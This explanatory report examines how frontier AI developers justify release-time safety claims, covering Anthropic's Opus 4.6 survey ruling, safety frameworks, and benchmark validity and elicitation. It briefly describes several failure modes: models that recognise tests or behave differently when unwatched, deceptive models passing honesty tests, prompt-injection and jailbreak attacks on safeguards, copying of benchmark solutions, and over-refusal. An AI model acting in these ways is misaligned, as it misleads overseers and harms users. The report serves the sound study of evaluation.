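# "Vibes-based" assurance in frontier AI: what evidence supports safety claims at release

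## What does it mean to say that AI safety claims rest on "vibes"?

"Vibes-based assurance" is a critics' name for the way AI companies justify releasing frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all build them. A developer that releases one makes a safety claim, meaning a statement that the model, or its use under given conditions, does not pose more than a stated risk. Assurance means justified confidence in that claim, and also the work of producing it. "Vibes" is slang for a general feeling. Critics complain that the companies are confident in their safety claims but that the justification is weak or not public.

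Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews new models, read the company's safety report and wrote in *Claude Opus 4.6* that the model was getting past every test meant to rule out danger. By his account, Anthropic responded by surveying its staff, and then "the higher-ups choose to proceed based on vibes". The survey asked whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, confirmed in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D"* (2026) that Anthropic's finding rested primarily on the answers of 16 employees.

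The AI policy analyst Peter Wildeford had already used the word about Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025. He wrote that he saw "a concerning shift from benchmarks to vibes", and Mowshowitz quoted him in his review *Claude Opus 4.5*. Mowshowitz used the word again in *Claude Opus 5* in July 2026, complaining that models had fully saturated the autonomy tests, scoring so high that the tests no longer separated safe models from dangerous ones, and that he saw no sign of a fix. The underlying worry is older than the slang. In March 2024, Chris Painter, METR's policy director, told Time, "The evals [evaluations] are not ready."

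These critics generally did not think the models were unsafe. Wildeford judged Opus 4.5 safe enough, and Mowshowitz thought Anthropic was correct to release Opus 4.6. Mowshowitz objected to the process, which had probably produced the right answer this time but which he thought was not on track to do so reliably with a stronger model.

### Three complaints under one word

Calling a safety claim "vibes" may mean that there is no evidence for it. Sometimes this is roughly fair. When several companies began to say that their newest models might have dangerous biological capabilities but that safeguards kept the danger in check, *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load bearing* compared what each had published about those safeguards. OpenAI and especially Anthropic had given a reasonable outline and decent evidence. Google DeepMind's report contained almost no information. xAI mentioned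 "filters" without explaining what they were or how well they worked.

Missing evidence is hard to tell apart from withheld evidence. In its report on Opus 4.5, Anthropic mentioned tests by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, but gave no results. For nuclear risks, the company relies on a federal agency that shares only high-level metrics and guidance with it because of confidentiality. Some of this secrecy is defensible. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) accepts that many safety-relevant details are legitimately confidential and take an expert to interpret. Still, it is plainly wrong to say in general that Anthropic, the main target of the word "vibes", offers no evidence, since its Opus 4.5 report ran to 150 pages.

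A different complaint is that the 150 pages may not bear on the claim. After reading Anthropic's report on Claude 4, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist suggested in *nostalgebraist's shortform* that a company would publish a similar report if it released a deceptive model while wrongly believing that it had checked enough. In probability terms, a test result supports a claim only to the extent that the result is more likely when the claim is true than when it is false. To use invented numbers, if an honest model passes an honesty test 99% of the time and a deceptive model that recognises the test passes 95% of the time, a pass multiplies the odds that the model is honest by only 0.99/0.95, or about 1.04. Adding more tests of the same sort helps little, because a model that recognises one will probably recognise the others.

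Saturated benchmarks have the same weakness. Once every new model passes a biology quiz, the results no longer distinguish a model that could help build a weapon from one that can only reproduce textbook knowledge. The reasoning that links evidence to a verdict can also be weak. *Parv Mahajan's shortform* agreed with Anthropic's conclusions about the chemical and biological risks of Claude Opus 5 but found serious problems of rigour in the argument for them.

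The remaining complaint is about the rule for turning evidence into a decision. Anthropic distinguishes tests that can rule a danger out from tests that can rule it in. According to the Opus 4.5 report, even a positive result on a rule-in test is not decisive, because the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the decision "considering the totality of the evidence". Mowshowitz accepted that someone has to have this authority, but he wanted a positive rule-in result to bind the company except in extraordinary circumstances. When a test could no longer rule a danger out, he wanted a new test, but saw the company relying on something like "our vibes after looking at it". Weighing many kinds of evidence together is reasonable, but an outsider given the same results could not work out what the decision would be, or name a result that would have reversed it.

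Most critics who use the word mean that the evidence does not bear on the claim or that nobody outside the company can see the decision rule. They usually mean both, because as test results become less relevant to the claim, the decision depends more on judgement. In a comment that Mowshowitz reproduced in February 2026, Painter said that question-and-answer tests that models do not saturate had become hard to find, so testers had moved either to quick surveys of researchers or to slow and costly trials with human participants. Surveys are faster, which gives a company in a hurry a reason to prefer them.

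### How a model reaches release

A developer first trains a model to predict the next word in a very large body of text. It then trains the model further, using feedback from people and other AI systems, to be useful and to refuse harmful requests. Along the way it saves snapshots, often including "helpful-only" versions that haven't been trained to refuse. The helpful-only versions matter for safety testing because a refusal doesn't show whether the model could have answered.

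Developers decide what to test for using their safety frameworks, which are published policies on which dangers they look for and what they do when they find them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve companies with such a policy. The frameworks set thresholds, levels of capability or risk at which the developer promises stronger protection. One of Anthropic's thresholds, for example, is the ability to give substantial help to a moderately resourced state weapons programme. Ruling out a threshold means showing with evidence that the model has not reached it, which is a higher standard than judging that it is unlikely to have done so.

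The developer then runs dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether the model can do something that could cause severe harm. In a typical hacking test, the model has to break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden string of text. The result depends heavily on elicitation, the effort spent on drawing out a model's full ability. METR's staff told Time that, to test whether a model could copy itself across the internet, they searched for the prompts that worked best, gave the model tools, and trained it further on skills the task required. Failure after that much help is much stronger evidence that a model lacks the ability than failure on a first attempt without help.

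Some tests measure uplift, which is how much better people do a harmful task with the model than with the other means they have. For Opus 4.5, Anthropic compared virology protocols written by people who had only the internet with protocols written by people who also had the model. The group with the model scored 1.97 times as high. Anthropic had said in advance that a ratio above 2 would be an important signal. It had also cautioned that writing a protocol may correlate poorly with carrying one out in a laboratory.

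Red-teaming is less scripted. People or programs look for ways the model or its protections can fail. For example, a specialist in biodefence might spend days pressing a model for ideas and noting where its errors would thwart an attacker. The specialist who did this with Opus 4.5 reported that, unlike earlier models, it produced some creative ideas that were credible, and Anthropic called the results a preliminary early warning sign.

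If the tests show real capability, the developer adds safeguards to limit the harm the model could do. These include refusal training, monitoring, limits on who gets access, and classifiers, separate programs that screen the model's inputs and outputs. Anthropic lets ordinary users search for security flaws in source code, the code programmers write, with Claude Opus 5 because developers do this every day to fix their own products. It blocks the same search in compiled programs, where the person looking is more often an attacker.

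Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute described the process to NPR as a cycle of tests and fixes that leads up to a decision on release (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026). The cycle is less tidy inside a company, because red-teaming and uplift trials take a long time. Anthropic therefore ran them for Opus 4.5 on an earlier snapshot, so part of its evidence concerned a slightly different model from the one it released.

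Senior staff decide whether to release a model, and the developer publishes a system card, which reports the model's tests, risks and safeguards at release. Nearly everyone outside the company relies on this card for evidence of the model's safety. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6 covers capabilities, safeguards, user wellbeing, honesty, the model's safety when it acts on a user's behalf, and its alignment (roughly, whether it behaves as its developers intend).

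### Four things "safe" can mean

System cards mix several kinds of claim, and evidence for one can be worthless for another. Anthropic's risk summary for Claude Opus 5 has at least three kinds in a single passage. The first is about what the model can do, and Anthropic claims that it "is not close to substituting for" the company's researchers. The second is about what the model will do, and Anthropic claims that it poses very low alignment risk. The third is about safeguards against misuse. Anthropic treats the model as able to help with known chemical and biological weapons, though not with new ones, so it applies a set of protections called ASL-3.

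For some years, safety arguments relied mainly on the claim that the model cannot do harm. Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* called this "safety-through-incompetence", meaning that a model that fails a biology quiz is not going to help anyone build a bioweapon. To support the claim, testers have to show that the model still fails when they try hard to make it succeed with refusals switched off, and that it fails by enough to allow for tricks users will find later. A single success refutes the claim. It also goes out of date, because each generation of models can do more than the last.

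**The model will not do harm.** This claim concerns the model's disposition, since a model may be able to deceive its users and never do so. Good evidence would be how it behaves when it has the chance to misbehave and doesn't think anyone is watching, but that evidence is getting harder to obtain. The OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam, whom NPR quoted, wrote that developers are losing the ability to evaluate models "in contexts where they believe they are not being watched". Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the loss of human control over AI, judged in a post that current alignment assessments are less reliable than system cards imply. Evidence can apparently still support a narrow claim about disposition when it can't support a sweeping one. Alex Mallen, who works at Redwood, told NPR that there is now "pretty strong evidence" against the specific fear that today's models game their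 tasks in pursuit of some very long-term goal.

**Safeguards stop the harm.** This claim concedes that the model has the dangerous capability and relies on safeguards to contain it. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* argues that developers should therefore test a model both before and after they add safeguards. The first test shows what harm the model could do if someone bypassed the safeguards or stole its weights, the file of numbers that makes it up. The second shows whether the safeguards hold. If developers test only afterward, a refusal could mean either that the model lacks the dangerous knowledge or that the safeguards are suppressing it. The claim also has to specify the attacker, because a developer could call a model robust based on tests that allow one attempt or many. Anthropic measured how often hidden instructions in outside material could hijack Opus 5, and Mowshowitz reported that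 the attack worked 0.2% of the time with one attempt and 2.0% with fifteen.

**The remaining risk is acceptable.** Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, in an outside review of a Google DeepMind safety argument, write that a developer should show "that the risk of harm is within an acceptable bound". This requires an estimate of the risk and a bound to compare it with. Tests can inform the estimate but can't set the bound, which depends on who would suffer the harm, what the model is good for and how much danger people are willing to accept in return. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) therefore has the developer write down, as "objectives", what must be true for the system to count as safe enough. If the developer hasn't done this, readers can't tell what rule the decision followed, or whether there was one.

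### How a drug or a reactor earns approval

Other industries have settled who sets the bound. Drug companies run their own clinical trials, as AI companies run their own tests, but Hatheway (2026) points out in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that they do so under a framework established by the US Food and Drug Administration. The agency then decides whether the drug goes on sale. Controlled trials also address much of the worry about evidence that does not bear on the claim. They compare patients who take the drug with similar patients who do not, so the results should differ depending on whether the drug works. Anthropic's virology trial borrowed that design, including a threshold fixed beforehand, but no official had the authority to block the release over the 1.97 result.

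An aircraft maker has to satisfy an aviation authority that a design meets published rules before the aircraft carries passengers. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), the United Kingdom formally introduced the safety case for nuclear power in 1965. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting, and the system's owners maintain it from early development until they decommission the system. When David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's launch safety reports, resigned, he called in an essay for AI companies to run like nuclear plants and busy airports. The News' *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* dates the essay to 3 October 2026.

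The comparison with drugs and reactors is imperfect, because an AI model may be able to detect that it is being tested, and stronger models arrive every few months. The same division of labour would still apply to frontier models, but it is mostly absent. The developer sets the threshold, chooses the tests, interprets the results and approves its own product. CAISI tests models under voluntary agreements. Private testers work on terms that the developer largely sets, and some told Axios, in *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), that they now get days with a model before release instead of weeks.

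## How does a developer decide that a model is safe enough to release?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all use some version of an if-then rule. If a model reaches a threshold, the company must have certain protections in place before releasing it. The rule works well when tests clearly show whether a model has reached the threshold. Tests of recent models often don't show this clearly, and in those cases the release decision depends heavily on who makes it and how they treat doubt.

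OpenAI's rule is in its Preparedness Framework, which in its April 2025 version covers biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI that speeds up its own improvement. A model counts as "High" if it could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A model counts as "Critical" if it could open new routes to harm, and OpenAI needs safeguards even during development. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, and the company's leadership decides.

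Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. Under its Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025, it runs early-warning tests meant to warn it before a model reaches a level, in time to prepare. Once a model reaches one, the company writes a safety case, which an internal governance body must find adequate before the company releases the model publicly.

Anthropic follows its Responsible Scaling Policy. For Claude Opus 4.6, specialist teams tested the model for dangerous abilities in biology, hacking and autonomous research and wrote a report, which a separate internal team then criticised. The company also consulted outside experts. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made the decision, as they had for Opus 4.5, according to Anthropic's system card.

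Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the policy in force at the time, publicly committed the company "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that kept the risk acceptable. If the company could not show that a model was sufficiently far below a threshold, it had to treat the model as if it had crossed that threshold. It had done this in 2025 with Claude Opus 4, which it released with stronger protections against biological misuse before it had established that the model needed them.

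A framework can only do this for the dangers it lists. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy had no formal threshold for hacking. Opus 4.6 solved nearly all the challenges in Cybench, a public set of hacking exercises, with thirty attempts at each. Anthropic concluded that its existing tests could no longer track hacking progress. The company said it would build harder tests and monitor more closely, but the policy did not require either.

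### From "it can't" to "the safeguards hold"

Anthropic made two kinds of argument about Opus 4.6 and biological weapons, one for each of two capability thresholds. The lower threshold concerns help for people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree. The model reached or passed the mark on every test for this threshold except one, which involved designing DNA to get past screening by companies that make DNA to order. Anthropic therefore relied on safeguards and released the model with the ASL-3 protections. For the higher threshold, which concerns state weapons programmes, Anthropic still argued that the model was not capable enough to reach it.

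Nearly all the automated tests for the higher threshold had stopped being informative, so this argument rested on red-teaming and trials with human participants. In a new round of the virology trial, participants with the model made an average of 6.6 critical errors out of a possible 18. Anthropic considered an average below 1.8 dangerous. The line had been 4.5 in earlier rounds, but the company lowered it after consulting experts, reasoning that even a few critical errors would stop someone in a real laboratory. Opus 4.6 was on the safe side of both lines, so the change didn't affect this ruling, but it made it easier for later models to pass, which matters when comparing rulings over time.

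By September 2026, release decisions depended more on safeguards. Anthropic released one model in two forms, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Fable, the version for general use, has extra safeguards that prevent it from doing certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. The underlying model can do these tasks, so Fable's safety in these areas depends on the extra safeguards. If they fail, the user has a much more dangerous tool.

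A claim that safeguards make a model safe needs more evidence than a claim that the model lacks a dangerous ability. If a model can't help with a weapon, it can't help even a patient, skilled attacker, and it doesn't matter much whether someone steals it. A company that relies on safeguards has to consider each kind of attacker and each way around the protections, and its tests go out of date as attackers adapt, even if the model never changes. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) recommends that developers make a strong case that users can't reliably get past the restrictions with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to defeat them, and that they take precautions against theft of the model's weights. Anthropic expects to meet this standard for the lower biological threshold but says it can't guarantee it, because attackers keep adapting.

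Companies usually argue that a model is safe enough to release because it has several layers of protection. Suppose, with invented numbers, that refusal training, an input filter and account monitoring each miss 10% of attacks. If the layers fail independently, one attack in a thousand gets through (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). But if every prompt that defeats the refusal training also defeats the filter, and monitoring still fails independently, one in a hundred gets through. Testing each layer separately would show a 10% miss rate in both cases, so the developer has to attack the whole system to find out how many attacks get through.

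### The ruling on Claude Opus 4.6

The hardest decision about Opus 4.6 concerned its ability to do AI research. Anthropic worries that a model able to do this research by itself could speed up AI progress so much that safety work falls behind. The relevant threshold, AI R&D-4, was the ability to do the whole job of a junior remote researcher at Anthropic.

Anthropic had built automated tests to show that a model fell short of this. Opus 4.6 passed most of them.

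| Task | Opus 4.6 | Anthropic's mark |
|---|---|---|
| Speed up a piece of low-level AI code | 190× with usual tools, 427× with experimental tools | 100× |
| Speed up the training of a small language model | 34× | 4× |
| Do scaled-down versions of staff research projects | 0.612 | 0.6 |
| Write a compiler for an unfamiliar language (complex tests) | 65.8% | 90% |
| Forecast a time series, hard version (lower error is better) | 5.86 | 5.3 |

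One of these margins, 0.612 against 0.6, is small enough for chance to matter. The first row is more troubling because the result depended heavily on the scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and organises its attempts. Anthropic estimated that a human expert would need about eight hours to make the code 200 times as fast and about forty hours to make it 300 times as fast. Opus 4.6 made it 190 times as fast with the company's usual scaffold and 427 times as fast with an experimental one. By Anthropic's estimates, the change of scaffold raised the same model's result from the equivalent of less than eight hours of expert work to more than forty.

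Anthropic acknowledged that this suggested the model had abilities its ordinary tools were not drawing out. It also said the tests no longer provided useful evidence for ruling out that the model had reached the threshold, so it relied mainly on a survey of sixteen technical staff. It asked them whether three months of improvements to the model's tools would more likely than not make it a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher. Eleven said this was unlikely, three said it was likely, and two said the model could already do the job.

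Anthropic then contacted the five who had given the worrying answers. By its account, each had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or became more pessimistic on reflection about what the model could do. Some of the original answers looked inconsistent. For example, a respondent might say that the model could replace a researcher but couldn't handle a week-long task even with human help. Anthropic reported the final result as 0 out of 16.

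That figure was slightly wrong. According to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), one of the five never directly answered the question. The accurate count was fifteen people who thought the threshold less than 50% likely and one who gave no direct answer.

The bigger problem is that the lowest probability the survey offered was "less than 50% likely". If all sixteen people had thought there was a 40% chance that the model could replace a junior researcher, they would all have chosen that option. Anthropic would then have reported 0 out of 16, even though a 40% chance does not rule out the possibility. METR suggested adding an option for less than 1%, or letting people write down a number.

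The follow-up conversations also biased the result. Anthropic went back to the five people whose answers implied danger, but apparently not to the other eleven, so any misreadings among the eleven would have gone uncorrected. METR saw summaries of the conversations and found no reason to think that the company had put strong pressure on anyone, but it noted that employees may feel more pressure in a conversation than in a survey. Staff could also see from the survey's title and opening lines that it would help decide whether the model needed the next level of protection. Anthropic had not said in advance how many positive answers would count as crossing the threshold, beyond expecting "many" from most parts of the company, so it is hard to say whether five out of sixteen would have been enough.

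METR also objected that AI could greatly accelerate research without completely replacing researchers, a problem that a better survey would not fix. A model might write all the code, run all the experiments and analyse all the results while people chose what to study. Every respondent could then truthfully say that the model could not replace a researcher, yet the danger that worried Anthropic could still arise.

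Anthropic has a decent defence. The five are known only because it published the original answers. It also called the ruling "more tenuous than for any previous model" and said it could not tell how far the model was from the threshold. Staff gave specific reasons for doubt, saying the model had trouble managing a week's work with normal ambiguity, revising a plan when new information came in, and keeping track of a large codebase. None of them thought the improvement over Opus 4.5 was larger than Opus 4.5's improvement over its predecessor.

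Wrongly ruling that the model had not crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold would also have mattered less than the argument over the survey suggests, because Anthropic in effect did most of what crossing it would have required. The threshold called for a level of security that Anthropic already had, and a written case explaining how it had reduced the risks from a model pursuing goals of its own. Anthropic had prepared a report on these risks anyway, and published it within days of the release. It had promised this after Opus 4.5 so that it would not have to depend on subjective judgements about the threshold.

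Mowshowitz, who accepted the release despite his complaint about "vibes", wrote that every other company's system was worse than Anthropic's. METR also agreed that the risk was very low, but it relied on its own tests and on months of public use of Opus 4.6 without any credible report of the model automating a dangerous field of research. METR said it would probably have disagreed based on the evidence in Anthropic's original report alone. The months of public use came after the release, so they can't have justified the decision, although they can show that it turned out well.

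Anthropic seems to have had better evidence than the survey. It mentioned in one sentence of the system card that the model had failed a significant number of real research tasks that an entry-level researcher would have found straightforward. These failures bear directly on the threshold. A list of the tasks, with the number of failures and the tools the model had, would have been more informative than the sixteen opinions.

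A model that fails many tests may still have the abilities they were meant to detect, because testers may just not have found the right prompt or tool. *What AI Evaluations for Preventing Catastrophic Risks Can and Cannot Do*, a 2024 paper by Peter Barnett and Lisa Thiergart, argues that tests can show that a model has at least a certain level of ability but can't rule out that it has more. A framework that depends on knowing when a model is still below a threshold therefore implies more confidence than the tests allow. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to halt frontier AI development. He thought that Anthropic's original commitments would probably have required it to stop developing AI for a time.

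The jump from 190 to 427 illustrates the argument. The argument is weaker when a model fails badly despite a serious effort to help it, because better tools are then less likely to close the gap. For Opus 4.6, there was no such gap to cite.

### Anthropic drops the pledge to pause

Anthropic replaced the policy on 24 February 2026, less than three weeks after it released Opus 4.6. Version 3.0 replaces the AI R&D-4 threshold with the ability to compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one. The new threshold is much closer to the danger that METR described, because it measures acceleration rather than the replacement of a junior employee. It is also a higher bar. Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic had previously used it to define the level above AI R&D-4, and that the company no longer commits to the written case that AI R&D-4 would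 have required.

The new policy also drops the pledge not to train or deploy a dangerous model without adequate safeguards. Anthropic argues that if it paused while others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace of development and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. So it now separates what it will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It will keep its current protections against biological and chemical misuse. Protection against theft by the most capable states is now only a recommendation for the industry.

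Anthropic's old pledge was weaker than it looked. A footnote allowed the company to lower its protections if a competitor was about to reach the same threshold without equivalent ones. The pledge also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because admitting it could trigger very expensive protections or a pause. That incentive could bias how people at the company interpret an ambiguous survey. Williams and Freund concluded that it was better for Anthropic to be honest about its constraints than to maintain a promise it wouldn't keep. But they also thought that dropping the promise made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, because breaking a public pledge would have caused a scandal and publishing a worrying report probably won't.

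In place of the pledge, Anthropic promises a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report must cover all the company's public models and any internal ones that pose significant extra risk, whereas a system card mostly describes one model. The report must explain why Anthropic thinks the benefits justify the risks. It must also estimate the overall risk and the marginal risk, which is how much Anthropic adds to the danger that other companies' models already pose. If a decision depends partly on the marginal figure, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company, must approve the report.

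This approach shows outsiders more of the company's reasoning but sets a less definite rule. At its higher thresholds, Anthropic recommends that a developer make a "strong argument" that catastrophe has not become significantly more likely. It concedes that companies may disagree about what makes a good argument, and says that third parties should ideally decide. Anthropic has since revised the policy again, and its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July.

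Anthropic's rulings on individual models have also changed. In May 2026 it concluded that Claude Opus 4.8 did not advance the capability frontier beyond the company's most capable model. In July it said much the same of Claude Opus 5, which it judged no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, a model it had already assessed as posing very low alignment risk. Comparing a new model with one already assessed is a sensible way to avoid repeating months of work, but the comparison is only as good as the earlier assessment. A model that is no more capable overall could still be better at one dangerous task. Its safeguards also have to be at least as strong as the earlier model's for the earlier conclusion to apply.

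### How much the frameworks commit companies to

SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, has tried to measure how much these policies promise. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded twelve of them on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They gave each company a score on each criterion, along with the supporting passages and their reasoning. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%.

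Stelling and colleagues graded written commitments, so Anthropic's score of 34% doesn't measure how safe the company is or how much it does of what it should. A careless company with a detailed policy could outscore a careful one with a vague policy. The grading also depended more on whether a commitment was present than on how good it was, and it involved judgement. The standard came from earlier work by Siméon Campos and others, and Campos is also an author of this paper.

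Comparing companies with one another is more useful, because it doesn't depend on AI firms matching the nuclear industry. A company that copied the best existing commitment on every criterion would score 51%, nearly three times the median. For governance, which includes who makes decisions and who checks them, it would score 75%, compared with a median of 20%. Most companies could apparently improve a lot here by copying one another's commitments.

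Copying one another's best commitments would help companies much less with risk analysis, the step that turns test results into a judgement about danger. Those commitments combined would score only 28% there. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. Many also avoided firm commitments on important decisions, saying for example that they "may consider" a pause. Stelling and colleagues concluded that outsiders would find it hard to predict what a company would do under its framework, or to tell afterwards whether it had kept its commitments.

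## What does a benchmark score show about safety?

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the results. Developers rely heavily on benchmarks because they are cheap to run and give every model the same test. Anthropic explains in *Building strong safety evaluations* (13 November 2026) that when it calls a model safer than the last one, it means that the model "scored better on a set of evals someone built".

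Even when a developer runs a benchmark carefully, the score supports a claim about harm only if several assumptions hold. Suppose a developer reports that a model scored 40% on a virology benchmark and concludes that the model can't help anyone make a biological weapon. For that to follow, the questions must measure knowledge of virology rather than, say, skill at multiple-choice exams, and an attacker must need that knowledge. The testers must also have drawn out everything the model knows, and the benchmark must be precise enough to distinguish 40% from a dangerous score.

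*What Did We Actually Measure?* (Batalis, 2026) recommends treating safety tests like any other experiment, and asking what each one measured and what claims that supports. Anthropic had already written in *Challenges in evaluating AI systems* (2023) that many evaluation suites are limited as indicators of what models can do or how safe they are.

### Measuring the right thing

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what its makers say it measures. Psychologists developed the idea for traits such as personality, which nobody can observe directly. A language model's "reasoning" and "harmlessness" can't be observed directly either. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) examined how well researchers address construct validity when they build language-model benchmarks. The Oxford-led team searched the proceedings of six leading AI conferences, and 29 experts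 reviewed the 445 papers that introduced a suitable benchmark.

Most of the papers (78.2%) defined what they were trying to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested. Alignment benchmarks often had this problem because researchers don't agree on what "harmless" means. Only 53.4% of the papers gave any evidence that the benchmark was valid. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and only 16.0% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

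A benchmark can easily measure something narrower than its name suggests. Bean and colleagues give the example of a maths benchmark that reuses questions from an exam that bans calculators. The exam's writers chose numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a high score doesn't predict how well a model handles arithmetic with large numbers, which is hard for language models.

The review covers only conference papers up to 2024 and leaves out tests that companies build and publish without peer review, including many of the dangerous-capability tests in system cards. Those tests could be better or worse than the ones it covers. Some of the coding was also a matter of opinion. When two reviewers independently read the same 46 papers, their agreement averaged 0.524, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

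The refusal rate, the share of requests that a model declines, is an example of a safety measure with weak validity. A model that declines more harmful requests is not necessarily safer. Citing Anthropic's post, Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* that a model could score well by refusing every question about suicide, and so fail to support someone in crisis or direct them to human help.

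In biology and hacking, the same measure can give a better score to a model that is less useful to honest users. Suppose one model refuses 98 of 100 harmful requests and 60 of 100 legitimate ones, while another refuses 95 of the harmful requests and 3 of the legitimate ones. A test that counts only refusals of harmful requests ranks the first model higher. Most people would prefer the second, unless the three extra harmful answers were very dangerous, and the refusal rate doesn't show whether they were. Anthropic therefore recommends measuring both kinds of failure, as does its guidance for researchers seeking grants, *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation*.

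A refusal to one question also shows little about how a model behaves in a long conversation. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* describes an example from Anthropic's post in which a user planning a romance scam claims to be helping a recently widowed relative find a financially secure partner. Each question may look harmless alone. In Anthropic's method, a second AI model plays the user and reacts to the tested model's answers. The tested model fails if any of its responses is inappropriate.

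Some newer tests are much closer to what people care about. In August 2026 Transluce, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, published a mental-health evaluation covering 77 model variants, more than 50,000 simulated conversations and 14 kinds of behaviour. To make the simulations more realistic, it used anonymised information from OpenAI and Anthropic about how real users talk to their chatbots. Transluce found that newer models were much better with users in obvious crisis but still sometimes struggled with creative writing and roleplay about suicide, a difference that a single refusal rate would have hidden.

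The best check on a benchmark's validity is whether its results predict how models behave in use. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports such a comparison. Models that often reasoned about a test's purpose obeyed warnings more often in real use than in comparable test cases, so the test overstated their bad behaviour. Still, models that scored better on the test tended to behave better in use. A benchmark can apparently rank models well even when its scores don't match the rate of bad behaviour in use. That helps a developer who wants to know whether training has improved a model, but it doesn't help much with deciding whether a model meets a threshold, which depends on the score itself.

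### Broken questions

A well-designed benchmark can still contain bad items. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 problems from real software projects, which experts had screened for quality. A model tries to fix the code, and hidden automated tests check whether it succeeded. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*, published in February 2026, reports a review of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not consistently solved over 64 runs. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each problem. They found that 59.4% of the 138 had faults in the tests or the description that made them extremely difficult or impossible, even for the most capable model or person.

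That is about 82 problems, so at least 16% of the full benchmark was faulty, and OpenAI hadn't audited the rest. The most common fault it described, in 35.5% of the audited problems, was a test so narrow that it rejected working solutions. Such faults make models look weaker than they are. This is a bigger problem when a company wants to show that its model lacks a dangerous ability than when it wants to advertise a coding tool, because the error makes the model look safer.

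SWE-Bench Pro was meant to be the replacement. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (OpenAI, July 2026) estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken too, and warns that faulty evaluations can misrepresent safety cases. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, AI agents and a human researcher judged 27.4% of the 731 public tasks faulty, while five software developers judged 34.1% faulty. In one task, the description specified a single space but the hidden test required two, so a model that followed the instructions would fail.

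These figures make the top scores on SWE-Bench Pro hard to interpret. A model that solved every sound task and failed every broken one would score between 66% and 73%. The best models scored 80.3%, up from 23.3% eight months earlier, so some of them must have passed broken tasks. OpenAI found that some tests were too shallow and accepted incomplete solutions. Artificial Analysis, a firm that ranks AI models, had dropped the benchmark in June after finding that some models copied the correct solution from a project's history. Errors in the benchmark therefore both lowered and raised scores, and a model's total score doesn't show which effect was larger.

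Tests of the same skill should roughly agree, which psychologists call convergent validity. But OpenAI's coding agent, running GPT-5.5, scored 31 on SWE-Bench Pro and between 64 and 84 on other tests, The Decoder reports. When Artificial Analysis replaced SWE-Bench Pro with a different benchmark, the agent's overall score rose from 65 to 76 and it overtook a rival, even though the model had not changed.

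The grading of behavioural tests has a similar weakness. No automatic check can decide whether a reply to a frightened user was appropriate, so developers often have another AI model grade it. Business Standard reports that Anthropic warns such a grader may pass a harmful answer because it includes a safety notice. Anthropic recommends checking AI graders against human experts before trusting them. OpenAI and Anthropic deserve some credit for publishing problems that cast doubt on evidence their own industry uses.

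### Testing the model at full strength

A benchmark score depends on the tools, prompts and number of attempts that testers give the model, as well as on the model itself. Meta once concluded from hacking tests that a model had no dangerous hacking abilities. When other researchers repeated the tests with better elicitation, the score on one set rose from 5% to 100%. Meta was right that the model lacked dangerous hacking abilities, but its test results hadn't supported that conclusion.

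Google DeepMind changed one of its own scores almost as much. It first reported about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability, with one attempt per task. It later recalculated the score to allow several attempts and got about 0.72. Allowing more attempts can produce an increase this large. A model with a 15% chance of succeeding at a task will succeed at least once in eight independent attempts about 73% of the time (1 − 0.85⁸).

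Whether to score one attempt or several depends on how someone would use the model. A programmer can ask for eight versions of a program, run them all and keep the one that works, so the score from several attempts is more realistic for coding and for much hacking. Someone following bad advice in a laboratory may lose weeks before noticing, and may never find out which of eight protocols was the good one. The single-attempt score is more realistic for that kind of work, unless the model or another tool can identify the best protocol.

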